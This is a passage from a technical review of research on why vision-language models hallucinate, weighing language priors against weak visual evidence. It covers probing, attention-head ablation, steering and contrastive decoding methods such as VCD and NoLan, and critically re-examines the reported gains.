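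Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers by steering, or adding a fixed vector to a model's internal values as it runs. They subtracted the average vector for ordinary pictures from the average for altered ones and added a multiple of the difference at every position. In a second method, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a vector into many separate features. They strengthened the 50 features most associated with altered pictures and weakened the 50 most associated with ordinary ones.

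They calculated the steering from 200 pictures and tested it on 293 others, using three models that started with 83.6% to 88.4% accuracy. Steering at the best of the five layers they tried raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest gain, at an early layer of InternVL2-8B, was 11 more correct answers, with 14 corrected and three made wrong. Steering at the crossover layer gained at most 0.3 points, so the competition between the two colours can be observed there but is hard to influence.

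We might have expected steering to correct more failures if the right colour was present in nearly all of them and needed only slight strengthening. The corrected answers also have more than one explanation. The steering vector was an average over objects of many colours, so it can't represent blue in particular. It may instead have made familiar colours less likely, which helps on altered pictures but could cause errors on ordinary ones.

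### Asking about each step

Fang and colleagues tested the two explanations with questions instead of internal measurements. In the beach example from their missing-word task, the picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, but a model given only the sentence guesses that the women are playing volleyball.

The test divides the task into four stages. In the first three, the model answers yes-or-no questions about the visible object, the true relations and the false relations. In the fourth, it completes the sentence. The table compares items on which the model kept a wrong text-only guess after receiving the picture with items on which it corrected the guess. Scores are averages across four models, in percent.

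| Stage | Example question | Kept the wrong guess | Corrected it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Object | Is soccer being played in the image? | 81.8 | 91.6 | 9.8 |
| 2. True relations | Are the women playing soccer? | 83.6 | 94.3 | 10.7 |
| 3. False relations | Are the women playing volleyball? | 24.1 | 57.8 | 33.7 |

The gap is by far the largest at the third stage, where the right answer is "no" instead of "yes" as in the first two. Fang and colleagues describe errors at this stage as a failure to exclude a misleading cue, but a model that answers "yes" whenever it is unsure would also do well on the first two stages and badly on the third, even if it couldn't tell who was playing what. When Gemma 3 4B kept its wrong guess, it scored 87.5% on the true relations and 16.1% on the false ones, so it answered "yes" to most statements of both kinds. In these cases the model may have detected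 both sports without connecting them to the right people, which is closer to a failure of vision than to a prior overriding correct perception.

A better test for an overriding prior uses only the items on which a model passed all three earlier stages. Fang and colleagues split these by whether the prior score from the text-only run was at least 0.99, meaning the wrong guess was at least 99 times as likely as the right word. Accuracy on the missing word was 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower under these very strong priors in all five models they tested. The largest drop was in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, from 97.7% (one error in 43 items) to 89.9% (ten errors in 99). With so few errors, this drop could be due to chance, although accuracy fell in all five models.

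Accuracy also stayed near or above 90% under the strongest priors. When a model had answered the simpler questions about a picture correctly, the prior seldom led it to a wrong final answer.

Rewording a sentence sometimes changed the model's answer. For each model, the researchers collected 100 pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different priors. Changing "a mushroom that a woman is holding up to her __" to "holding in front of her __" lowered the prior score of "nose" from 0.998 to 0.148, and the answer changed from "nose" to "face". A girl is smelling the mushroom, so "nose" seems a reasonable answer too. The researchers selected the pairs to show that such changes can happen, so the examples don't indicate how common the changes are.

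### From decodable to used

Several other studies find information in the network that the model's answers don't reflect. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) attribute poor results on visual tasks to the language model's difficulty interpreting the encoder's output. Models often performed at chance on the study's six tasks, even though probes at every layer did about as well as the encoder alone. The models' multiple-choice answers also resembled those they gave without pictures. For diagrams, *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) likewise found that probes could read each tested feature in the encoder and later in the language model.

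A successful probe shows that a classifier trained for the purpose can extract the information from the model's vectors. The model's later layers have no such classifier, and may use different directions in those vectors or not use them at all. Probes can also succeed without the image, since the word "banana" in a question is enough to predict "yellow". *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites a finding that probes and steering can overstate grounding unless researchers repeat the test with the image removed.

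Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, tested whether models use the information that probes can find. They asked ten models which quarter of a picture an object was in. For each quarter, they averaged a layer's internal vectors at the object's name in the question. They then shifted the vector at that position by a multiple of the difference between two averages, for example from "top left" towards "bottom right". If the model uses this information at that layer, its answer should move to the new quarter more often than after a random shift of the same size.

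The shift had almost no effect in the earliest layers, although earlier work had found position information there. It changed answers in all ten models from the middle layers onwards. In nine of the ten models, the effect peaked earlier for colour, typically by four to eight layers. This suggests that colour, which the arbitration study relied on, is especially easy for a model to use.

The effect also depended on the prompt. When the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", the shift had almost no effect on the immediate answer in eight of the ten models. The effect returned when the prompt asked the model to describe where the object was. Timing may partly explain the near absence of an effect with the step-by-step prompt, because a model that reasons first doesn't write its answer immediately. When Wang and Xu tested three models just before the models wrote the answer letter, the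 shift again raised the score of the intended answer.

Even when the scores change, a model's written answers may not. Pushing nine of the models towards a wrong quarter lowered the accuracy of their written answers by 8 to 21 points. The effect on the scores was largest in Janus-Pro, but its written answers did not become less accurate.

In *FADE* (2026), the attention layers, which move information between positions, on average favoured the right answer in both correct and hallucinated cases. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, pushed towards the wrong answer in the hallucinated cases. The paper treats the feed-forward layers as the source of language priors, but it analysed only ten wrong answers. Some part of the network also has to favour a wrong answer for the model to give it, and the feed-forward layers could be doing so because of misread visual information.

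### Which explanation fits which error

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used probes to check whether a model's layers contained both the object in question and its attribute, such as its colour, material or shape. They estimated that the evidence was present but not successfully used in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. After allowing for mistakes by the probes, they put the figures at at least 77.5% and 61.0%, so the evidence may have been missing in up to 39% of Qwen's errors.

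A model can fail to use visual evidence for reasons other than a language prior. It may register the colours of two cups but report the wrong cup's colour, or it may misunderstand the question. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, 2026) improved the accuracy of several model families by masking images to highlight the regions that the deeper layers treated as evidence. The masking could help by strengthening that evidence or by hiding a misleading scene.

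Changing the text and the image separately gives a more direct indication of why a model fails. *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used one set of tests that kept the image fixed while making the text more suggestive, and another that moved from the full scene to a close crop of the object. If a model goes wrong only when the text becomes more suggestive, the text caused the error. If it goes wrong on the full scene but not on the crop, the visual evidence was probably too weak. The models differed in which weakness they showed, so a single explanation is unlikely to fit them all.

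When a model answers a question wrongly but gets a simpler question about the same picture right, the best explanation is that the text overrode what it saw. In HalluScope, models said that a baseball cap was absent when asked directly, then accepted a question that assumed it was there. The same explanation may apply to wrong answers about recoloured objects, because the colour is easy to see and seems to reach the language model in most cases. Weak vision better explains many errors about small objects in cluttered scenes and tiny car emblems. Errors about five-legged animals probably involve both problems, since models strongly favoured "four" but often miscounted even without a familiar subject.

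Neither explanation of the invented fork has much direct support. Nearly all of these experiments test for something visible, such as a blue surface or an object's position, whereas the evidence against a fork is bare tabletop. The check in *NoLan* covered absent objects but performed badly on them. A fairer test would be to photograph the same tables with and without a fork, train a probe to tell the two apart, and check whether the probe still detects that the fork is absent when the model reports one.

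## Attempts to isolate the prior inside the network

If a language prior occupied its own part of a network, a researcher could switch that part off. The model would then stop adding nonexistent forks to its descriptions of tables but still report the forks visible in the image.

Most attempts have focused on attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each attention layer. Each head uses its own attention weights to gather information from other positions and adds the result to the vector at the current position. LLaVA-NeXT-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Researchers ablate a head by replacing its output with zeros or an average, then check which answers change.

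### Two questions about one picture

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, tested five open models with 3 to 10 billion parameters on 467 of the recoloured objects from Visual CounterFact. For a picture of a blue strawberry, for example, they asked either what colour "this" strawberry was or what colour a strawberry "usually" is.

In these models, the image mostly overrode stored knowledge, which is the reverse of the usual complaint that models answer from memory instead of looking. They answered at least 86% of the questions correctly when the picture had its normal colours or when the question was about the picture. When the picture was recoloured and the question asked for the usual colour, they got only 17.7% to 55.7% right, because they often gave the colour in the picture.

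To find out how models manage to answer from knowledge, the researchers kept only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly. This left 73 to 212 pictures, depending on the model. They then used activation patching at the last position of the input, copying the output of one head from the run with one question into the run with the other. They scored each head by how far this moved the answer:

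score = (lead after copying − lead before copying) / (lead in the source run − lead before copying)

The lead is the logit of the usual colour minus the logit of the picture's colour. Suppose "red" leads "blue" by 4 when the question is about strawberries in general, and trails by 6 when it is about the blue strawberry in the picture. If copying one head's output from the second run into the first cuts the lead of "red" from 4 to 1, that head's score is (1 − 4)/(−6 − 4) = 0.3.

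Most heads scored close to zero in both directions. Between 2.5% and 4.8% stood out, but some of these moved the answer away from that of the source run. The heads that moved it towards the source run's answer, called promoting heads in the study, made up 1.6% to 3.8% of the total. The researchers then set the output of all the promoting heads to zero at the last position. The table shows the percentage of answers that switched to the competing colour.

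| Model | Heads removed | Answers from knowledge that switched | Answers from the picture that switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0 | 7.5 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9 | 0.8 |
| PaliGemma-10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7 | 1.7 |

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models answer from the picture by default and need a few particular heads to answer from knowledge. They also describe the heads as sufficient to restore such an answer, but their numbers don't support this. Copying a single promoting head's output from the run about strawberries in general into the run about this strawberry changed at most 2.6% of the answers, so no single head is enough to make the model say "red".

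The researchers divide the heads into writing heads and routing heads. Writing heads are in the late layers and directly raise the score of a colour word. When the researchers converted the difference in a writing head's output between the two questions into token scores, the picture's colour was among the top 20 tokens in over 80% of cases. Routing heads mostly come earlier. Their output almost never points to a colour word, yet removing them changes the answer, so they probably control what information reaches later layers. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads gave about 20 percentage points more of their attention to the picture when the question was about "this" strawberry. In PaliGemma, the heads' attention barely changed, but they passed on different information.

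The researchers repeated the analysis with odd scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and found most of the same promoting heads, so the heads were not specific to colour. Removing the heads selected on these scenes changed 38% to 59% of the answers based on knowledge and 4% to 14% of the answers based on the picture, though each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures.

### Knowledge or instructions?

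The heads may encode the instruction in the question rather than the knowledge needed to answer it. The two runs differ only in their wording, so this method finds heads that respond to wording. If removing them erased the effect of "usually", the model would treat the question as one about the picture and answer "blue", even if its knowledge that strawberries are red were intact elsewhere in the network. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that their results may partly reflect how the model handles the two prompts.

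As a check, they kept the question fixed and compared the recoloured picture with the original. The first method had also selected about 61% of the heads found this way. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, removing the new set changed 40.6% of the answers based on the picture and only 1.4% of those based on knowledge, the reverse of the main result. LLaVA-NeXT showed a similar reversal, with 32.1% and 3.8%.

Two sets of heads with opposite effects are better evidence of separate pathways than one set alone. If answers from knowledge were just more fragile, removing either set should have changed them more than answers from the picture. This happened in both PaliGemma models. Removing the new set from PaliGemma-3B changed 35.7% of the answers from knowledge and 17.4% of those from the picture. The separation therefore looks fairly clean in some models but not in others.

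### Why patching the last position worked

These results seem to conflict with those of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, who replaced the vector at the last position and switched at most 1% of answers from the picture's colour to the familiar one. But Nooralahzadeh and colleagues changed only the picture, while Lietzow and colleagues' main experiment changed only the question.

In most of these models, a position can take in information only from earlier positions, and the image comes before the question. Two questions about the same image of a blue banana therefore produce identical vectors at the image positions. The vectors begin to differ at the first word that differs between the questions, and the last position collects the effects of that difference.

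When the picture changes instead, the two runs first differ at hundreds of image positions. Suppose a researcher takes the last position's vector from a run with a yellow banana and inserts it at a middle layer of a run with a blue one. The answer rarely becomes "yellow", because the remaining layers can still get "blue" from the image positions. To get "yellow", the researcher has to replace the vectors at those positions too.

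The choice of layer also matters. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched one middle layer in each model. Lietzow and colleagues patched every layer in turn and found most of the effect in the second half of the network, even in their check with different pictures. This is presumably because the last position already contained information about the colour by then. Patching the last position can therefore show when the answer arrives there, but it reveals little about how the model processed the picture earlier.

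### Pushing answers in both directions

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to make models rely more on knowledge or more on the picture. They used pictures of odd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had GPT-4o write sentences that invite the usual ending, such as "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%, and Gemma 3 12B gave it almost 100%. With the picture, both models gave "sun" a higher probability than "moon". Across more than 400 items per model, the usual word remained more likely only about a quarter of the time when the picture was shown.

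Using the logit lens, the researchers selected the 20 heads that most favoured the usual word, which we can call knowledge heads, and the 20 that most favoured the word matching the picture, or picture heads. In LLaVA-NeXT, the picture heads gave about 60% of their attention to the picture, and the knowledge heads gave it less than 30%. The researchers then changed the attention weights at the last position:

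- for picture heads, they multiplied the weights on the picture by 1 − λ;
- for knowledge heads, they multiplied the weights on the text by 1 + λ.

A positive λ favours knowledge and a negative λ favours the picture. Varying λ between −3 and 3 could lower the share of items on which the usual word was ahead to 16% in LLaVA-NeXT or raise it to 74%. In Gemma 3, the share rose from 18% to 83%. The same kind of change to 100 random heads had little effect.

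These large shifts required a drastic intervention. Attention weights normally lie between 0 and 1. At λ = 3, the formula multiplies the picture heads' weights by −2, so these heads subtract twice the picture information they would normally add. The measure of success also compares only two words. At λ = 3, the usual word's average rank among all possible next tokens in LLaVA-NeXT fell from 3rd to 31st, so the model preferred "moon" to "sun" but would probably have written neither. At λ = 10, its image captions broke down into repeated fragments.

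Ortu and colleagues also tested whether the models need the picture heads for visual tasks in general. They set these heads' attention to the picture to zero, and accuracy on 1,000 POPE questions didn't change in either model. They conclude that the heads matter only when the picture conflicts with the model's knowledge. However, this test used a milder intervention (λ = 1), and other heads may have supplied the same information.

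The feed-forward layers mostly favoured the usual word, but changing the last three had only a small effect. Repeating the head selection on Visual CounterFact recovered 13 or 14 of the 20 picture heads, depending on the model, and 10 of the 20 knowledge heads. The knowledge heads therefore seem to depend more on the task.

Golovanevsky and colleagues steered the model instead of selecting heads. They gave a model each altered picture twice, once with the question about "this" strawberry and once with the question about "most" strawberries. They subtracted the second run's vector at the last position from the first run's and averaged the result over the dataset. Adding this average at several consecutive layers pushes a model towards answering from the picture, and subtracting it pushes the model towards answering from prior knowledge.

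The table shows how often this produced the intended answer, in percent.

| Model | Colour, towards picture | Colour, towards knowledge | Size, towards picture | Size, towards knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 89.9 | 57.2 | 66.9 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6 | 56.8 | 85.5 | 52.4 |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0 | 46.3 | 71.4 | 45.2 |

Steering towards the picture was easier in every case, which fits the idea that these models answer from the picture by default. But the tests covered only cases that a model had first answered wrongly, so the success rates don't show how many correct answers the same vector would spoil.

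Adding the vector may also do little more than reword the question, since it represents the difference between "this" and "most". It would have to act as a stronger rewording than changing the word itself, though. In LLaVA-NeXT, the vector raised the share of attention on the picture by up to 40 percentage points, while changing the word raised it by 13.

### Heads that copy a false number

In the experiments described so far, the knowledge came from training. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) instead studied false information in the prompt. They first asked three models with about 7 billion parameters to count the objects in a picture. When a model counted correctly, they asked it to describe the image using a prompt that overstated the count by one to five. For example, if a model had correctly counted three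 waterlilies, they might ask it to describe the four waterlilies in the image.

The models accepted the false number in roughly 20% to 40% of cases when the picture had two to four objects, and in up to 80% to 90% when it had more. One description mentioned 59 cats in a picture of nine. The models were also less confident in their own counts when there were more objects, which fits the fork calculation.

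The researchers ablated each head separately by replacing its output at every position with its average over all positions. They ranked the heads by how often this changed the false number to the true one, then removed the top few together. The table shows the percentage of responses that gave each number.

| Model | Heads removed | False number, before | False number, after | True number, before | True number, after |
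|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 10 | 42.6 | 1.4 | 45.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3 | 56.5 | 3.2 | 37.7 | 70.7 |
| Janus-Pro | 10 | 64.1 | 10.2 | 30.5 | 70.9 |

Removing random heads from the same layers lowered the share of false numbers by only 2 to 6 percentage points. Removing the targeted heads also reduced errors about colour. When a prompt asked for a description of a purple banana but the image showed a yellow one, acceptance of the false colour fell from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. Part of this improvement came from responses that no longer mentioned a colour, which made up 10% to 16% of the total after the removal.

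Side effects were small at these settings. Ordinary counting improved by about four points in LLaVA-OneVision and changed by about one point in the other two models. Scores on MM-Vet, a test of varied visual skills, changed by less than two points. Qwen2-VL's score on copying a sentence fell from 100% to 96%.

However, the results depended heavily on the number of heads removed. Removing three heads from Qwen2-VL corrected about 67% of the false numbers, but removing ten corrected only 3%. Rudman and colleagues suggest that the extra removals interfered with the model's general ability to write. Removing ten heads worked best in the other two models, so no single set works best for every model.

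Many of these heads are in the first layers. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, which both use Qwen2 as their language model, share their top two heads and half of their top ten. This suggests that the copying mechanism came from the language model and persisted through visual training. But not all of the heads appear to copy text. The most influential head in Janus-Pro attends almost entirely to the image, and it is unclear why removing it makes the model copy less.

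### Describing a change and undoing it

In *Prior Directions*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched directions, rather than attention heads, for the influence of text. They also tested whether the directions that best describe a change are the best ones to edit.

In their task, a model receives a screenshot of professional software and an instruction, and has to choose which of four regions contains the right button or menu. The researchers added a stale cue, an invented sentence saying that an earlier screen had shown the target in a different region. The current screenshot still showed the right answer. As a control, they used an irrelevant sentence about the software's settings.

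The models tested were InternVL3.5, MiniCPM-V-4.5, Qwen3-VL and Holo2, each with about 8 billion parameters. The stale cue made them lose 4.1% to 33.5% of their answers, depending on the model and wording, while the irrelevant sentence made them lose 1.5% to 3.7%. Between 69% and 99% of the answers lost to the stale cue switched to the region named in the cue.

For 500 screenshots per model, the researchers recorded the vector at the last position in each late layer, once with the stale cue and once with the irrelevant sentence. They subtracted one from the other to get the change caused by the cue. They used 400 of these changes to find the 32 directions along which the changes varied most, then measured how much of the change in the other 100 cases lay along those directions.

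The measure is a share of squared length. If a change is 3 units along one direction and 4 along a perpendicular one, its squared length is 9 + 16 = 25, and the first direction captures 9/25, or 36%. The vectors in these models have 4,096 dimensions, so 32 random directions would capture about 0.8% of a change. The fitted directions captured 49.7% to 64.0%, so much of the cue's effect was similar across screenshots.

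The researchers repeated the fitting with shuffled pairs, subtracting the irrelevant-sentence vector for one screenshot from the stale-cue vector for another. These differences mix the effect of the cue with other differences between the two cases. The resulting directions captured 38.3% to 51.1% of the real change, less than the correctly matched ones in every model. They still captured far more than random directions, so much of the apparent success doesn't depend on isolating the cue's effect in each case.

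For the editing test, the researchers found 66 failures across the four models. In each, the model was right with the irrelevant sentence but chose the named region with the stale cue. They took the change that the cue had caused in that case, kept only the part along 16 fitted directions, and subtracted a quarter of it at each late layer:

edited vector = vector with the cue − 0.25 × (part of the change along the fitted directions)

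They also split the edits from shuffled pairs into a part along the matched directions and a part perpendicular to them, then scaled each part to the size of the matched edits.

| Edit | Corrected | Still chose the named region | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from matched pairs | 60 | 0 | 6 |
| Directions from shuffled pairs | 59 | 1 | 6 |
| Shuffled, part along the matched directions | 59 | 0 | 7 |
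| Shuffled, part at right angles to them | 20 | 44 | 2 |
| Random directions | 7 | 59 | 0 |

Directions that captured more of the change did not produce noticeably better edits. This can happen because much of the change may have no effect on which option the model chooses. Suppose a cue changes a vector by 5, 3 and 1 units along three directions, and only the third affects the answer. The first two directions capture 34/35 (97%) of the change, measured by squared length, but removing them doesn't correct the answer. Removing the third does, although it captures only 3%.

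In the real experiment, the matched and shuffled sets of directions overlapped by only 40% to 51% overall, but 66% to 85% of the shuffled edit, by squared length, lay along the matched directions. The edits were more alike than the directions partly because both edits used the same case's real change. The shuffled pairs affected only which parts of that change the edit kept.

The two edits may also differ more than the near tie suggests. Both corrected every failure in Qwen3-VL and Holo2, so neither could do better there. All the tests used the same edit strength, and weaker edits might have shown a difference.

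The edit is also not a practical remedy. It requires a second run of the same case without the stale cue, and Gong and colleagues chose cases in which that run gave the right answer. Anyone who had that run could use its answer instead. The researchers present the method as a way to diagnose models. Their 66 cases are all failures, so the counts don't show how the edits would affect correct answers.

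### Removing caption directions from the picture

Saini and colleagues tried to reduce invented objects with a method that doesn't need a second run. They found the directions along which the vectors of caption tokens vary most, which they take to carry the linguistic bias, and removed those directions from the image vectors. The share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52.8% to 45.6% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 35.2% to 29.8% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In pictures with a dining table, mentions of absent people, cups and bottles fell by more than half on average.

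These errors closely resemble the invented fork. But as in the experiment with screenshots, a successful edit doesn't show what the directions represent. The researchers chose these directions because captions vary along them, not because they link tables with cups. LLaVA-1.5 also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects present (75.1%, down from 77.9%), so some of its improvement may come from naming fewer objects. That can't explain the result for Qwen2.5-VL, which mentioned as many real objects as before.

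### How much separation this amounts to

Lietzow and colleagues came closest to removing one influence while sparing the other, but they kept only pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly. This excluded the errors that matter most for hallucination, such as answering "red" when asked about a particular blue strawberry. Their experiment therefore shows what a model needs to answer from knowledge when asked to, but not whether removing the same attention heads would correct a model that answers from knowledge when it should describe the picture.

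The experiments on heads and steering also studied influences other than the one suspected of adding the fork. The strawberry question was a request for general knowledge, the waterlily prompt contained a false number, and the sentence about the earlier screen gave a false location, whereas nobody requests or mentions the fork. When Rudman and colleagues removed the heads that copied false numbers, accuracy on POPE rose by at most one percentage point. We would expect a larger improvement if those heads also carried expectations about which objects go together.

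The relevant heads are also in different layers. Many of those that copied false numbers are in the first layers, while those that supported answers about usual colours are mostly in the second half of the network. This makes sense if a model can copy a number from the prompt but has to retrieve a usual colour from what it learned in training. Removing one kind of textual influence may therefore leave another untouched.

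These models all have only 3 to 12 billion parameters, and the relevant heads may be harder to isolate in larger ones. In PaliGemma-3B, removing a single head changed 58.7% of the answers from knowledge. In PaliGemma-10B, removing the most influential head that Lietzow and colleagues list changed only 18.1%. In Qwen2.5-VL, the figure fell from 41.1% in the 3-billion-parameter model to 9.4% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Removing the whole group of heads still changed most of the answers in the larger models, but the effect was spread over more heads.

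## Attempts to subtract or train away the prior

Unlike removing attention heads or directions, contrastive decoding adjusts the model's output scores without changing the network. If the language prior adds a separate amount to the score of "fork", a researcher should be able to estimate that amount by running the model without a usable picture, and then subtract it.

### The subtraction rule

The model runs twice on the same text, once with the picture and once with the picture removed or spoiled. Each possible next token then gets a new score:

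adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the image − a × score without it

The number a sets the strength of the correction, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose a is 1 and the kitchen photograph shows a blurred piece of cutlery beside a plate.

| Token | Score with the image | Score without it | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| spoon | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

Without the correction, the model writes "fork". That word leads because of the text, since the picture lowered its score by 0.2 and raised the score of "spoon" by 1. With the correction, the model writes "spoon". This fixes an error if the blurred object is a spoon but causes one if it is a fork, and it is impossible to tell which from the four scores.

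Subtraction can also promote absurd words. If "violin" scored −1 with the image and −6 without it, its adjusted score would be 4, and it would outscore both "fork" and "spoon". *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a plausibility cutoff borrowed from earlier work on text. The cutoff keeps only tokens whose probability with the image is at least β times that of the most probable token. At the paper's usual β of 0.1, "violin" is removed because it is only 0.05 times as probable as "fork", while "spoon", at 0.82 times, stays in.

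The rule doesn't actually shrink the prior. We can rearrange it as

adjusted score = score without the image + (1 + a) × (score with the image − score without it)

The prior keeps its full weight, and the picture's contribution is multiplied by 1 + a. Setting a = 1 exactly corrects a model that gives the image half its proper weight. In the earlier calculation with a clear picture, it would bring the probability of a fork back from 0.56 to 0.29. Barua and colleagues fitted image weights of 0.59 to 0.93, for which the right values of a run from about 0.7 down to 0.08, so a = 1 would overcorrect all four of their models.

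The rule also amplifies the context prior, because that prior reaches the model through the picture. In the earlier example, the general scene raised the model's probability for a fork that was not in the picture from 0.80 to 0.89. Doubling the picture's contribution raises it to 0.94.

### What to subtract

Leng and colleagues' method, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), adds random noise to the picture for the second run. They had noticed that adding noise to a picture of a black banana made the model give less probability to "black" and more to "yellow" and "green". Noise also made models wrongly report more of the objects that often appear with dining tables. They concluded that noise brings out the priors they wanted to subtract.

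Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, removed the picture altogether. Because the picture's influence fades as a description gets longer, their method, M3ID, subtracts more strongly at each step. The strength at token t is

a = e^(λt) − 1

where λ is a constant. If λ were 0.02, a would be 0.02 at the first token and 1.7 at the fiftieth. The method skips the subtraction when the model is very confident, since nobody needs a picture to write "butter" after "peanut". In captions by a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, M3ID cut the percentage of hallucinated objects by 25%. Favero and colleagues also report a 21% improvement in accuracy on POPE, which is harder to explain. A yes-or-no answer comes at the start of the output, where a small λ leaves almost nothing to subtract.

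In *Mitigate Language Priors in Large Vision-Language Models by Cross-Images Contrastive Decoding*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the second run a different photograph because a model may behave oddly without any picture. They reasoned that the words, and so the language prior, would stay the same while the visible objects changed. When the two runs produce almost identical probabilities, the method leaves the scores unchanged, on the assumption that grammar determines the next word.

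NoLan, by Ren and colleagues, goes back to a run with no picture. Its simple version fixes a at 1. The other, NoLan-Plus, subtracts more when the picture makes little difference to the output:

a = 0.8 × (tanh(1/D) + 1)

D is the average of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between the outputs with and without the picture. Tanh maps any positive number to a value between 0 and 1, so the strength always lies between 0.8 and 1.6.

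| Method | Input to the second run | Strength a | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | The picture with noise | Usually 1 | Plausibility cutoff |
| M3ID | No picture | Grows with the length of the text | No subtraction when the model is confident |
| Cross-image decoding | A different picture | 1 to 3, higher when the runs agree | No subtraction when the runs are nearly identical, plus the cutoff |
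| NoLan-Plus | No picture | 0.8 to 1.6, higher when the runs agree | None |

In practice, NoLan-Plus adapts very little. Putting the average divergences Ren and colleagues measured into the formula gives *a* values of about 1.59 for wrong answers and 1.45 for right ones. On the MSCOCO version of POPE, the adaptive rule improved LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points over the fixed rule.

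The choice of second input matters much more. Zhao and colleagues compared three choices using LLaVA-1.5. With ordinary sampling, 54.6% of the model's descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. Subtracting a run without a picture left this figure unchanged. Subtracting a run with a random picture lowered it to 46.6%, and using the least similar picture in a collection of about 40,000 lowered it to 43.8%. These unequal results suggest that the prior is not a single quantity that any of these runs could reveal.

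### Comparing with the right baseline

Leng, Ren, Zhao and their colleagues all compared their methods with ordinary sampling. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue that much of the apparent success comes from this choice of baseline.

In one of their examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B answers a question about a cell phone that isn't in the picture, giving "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding always gives the right answer, while sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. The plausibility cutoff removes every token with a probability below a tenth of the top token's, which here is 9.12%. This eliminates "yes", so sampling becomes as accurate as greedy decoding without using the second run.

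To measure the cutoff's effect, Yin and colleagues added it alone to ordinary sampling and tested three models on the three versions of POPE that use GQA pictures. The cutoff produced more than half of VCD's improvement in all nine comparisons and over 90% in three. Only those three support their summary that the cutoff accounts for nearly all of the gains.

NoLan has no cutoff, but its rule also makes sampling more like greedy decoding. Suppose the run without a picture favours neither answer about the cell phone. With a = 1, the rule doubles the logit gap between "yes" and "no", which lowers the probability of "yes" from 8.8% to 0.9%. Ren and colleagues found that NoLan made the output much less random, which they present as a benefit.

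They left greedy decoding out of their main comparison, but Yin and colleagues tested it with the same model and dataset. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy, in percent, on the MSCOCO version of POPE from both studies.

| Decoding | Tested by | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Ren and colleagues | 83.3 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
| Sampling with VCD | Ren and colleagues | 87.7 | 85.4 | 80.9 |
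| Sampling with NoLan-Plus | Ren and colleagues | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.8 |
| Greedy | Yin and colleagues | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| Greedy with VCD | Yin and colleagues | 88.6 | 86.2 | 81.9 |
| Greedy, but "yes" if the answers are close | Yin and colleagues | 89.6 | 87.3 | 83.6 |

NoLan-Plus scores almost exactly the same as plain greedy decoding and makes the same kinds of error. On the random version, NoLan-Plus recognised 76.1% of the objects present, and 97.3% of its "yes" answers were right. The greedy results imply 76.3% and 97.3%. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two studies may have differed in details such as prompt wording. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, NoLan-Plus scored 0.6 to 2 points higher than Yin and colleagues' greedy decoding, so it may improve on greedy decoding for that model.

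### More "yes" answers for every picture

VCD changes greedy answers, and on the random version of POPE it improves them. Yin and colleagues traced the improvement to the model answering "yes" too rarely. The correct answer is "yes" for half of POPE's questions, but LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to only 39.2% of those in the random version. VCD raised the share to 46.4%, mostly by correcting answers that had missed an object. On the adversarial questions about GQA pictures, the model already answered "yes" too often, at 54.0%. VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

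With only the noisy picture, the model answered "yes" to 28.2% of the random MSCOCO questions. The noise had made it miss objects rather than report absent ones, so subtracting the noisy run pushed answers towards "yes". This is the opposite of what Leng and colleagues intended, at least for yes-or-no questions.

Two crude substitutes for VCD worked about as well, though neither improves the model's use of the image. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt raised accuracy on the random version from 87.1% to 87.6%. Answering "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close raised it to 89.6%, higher than VCD did.

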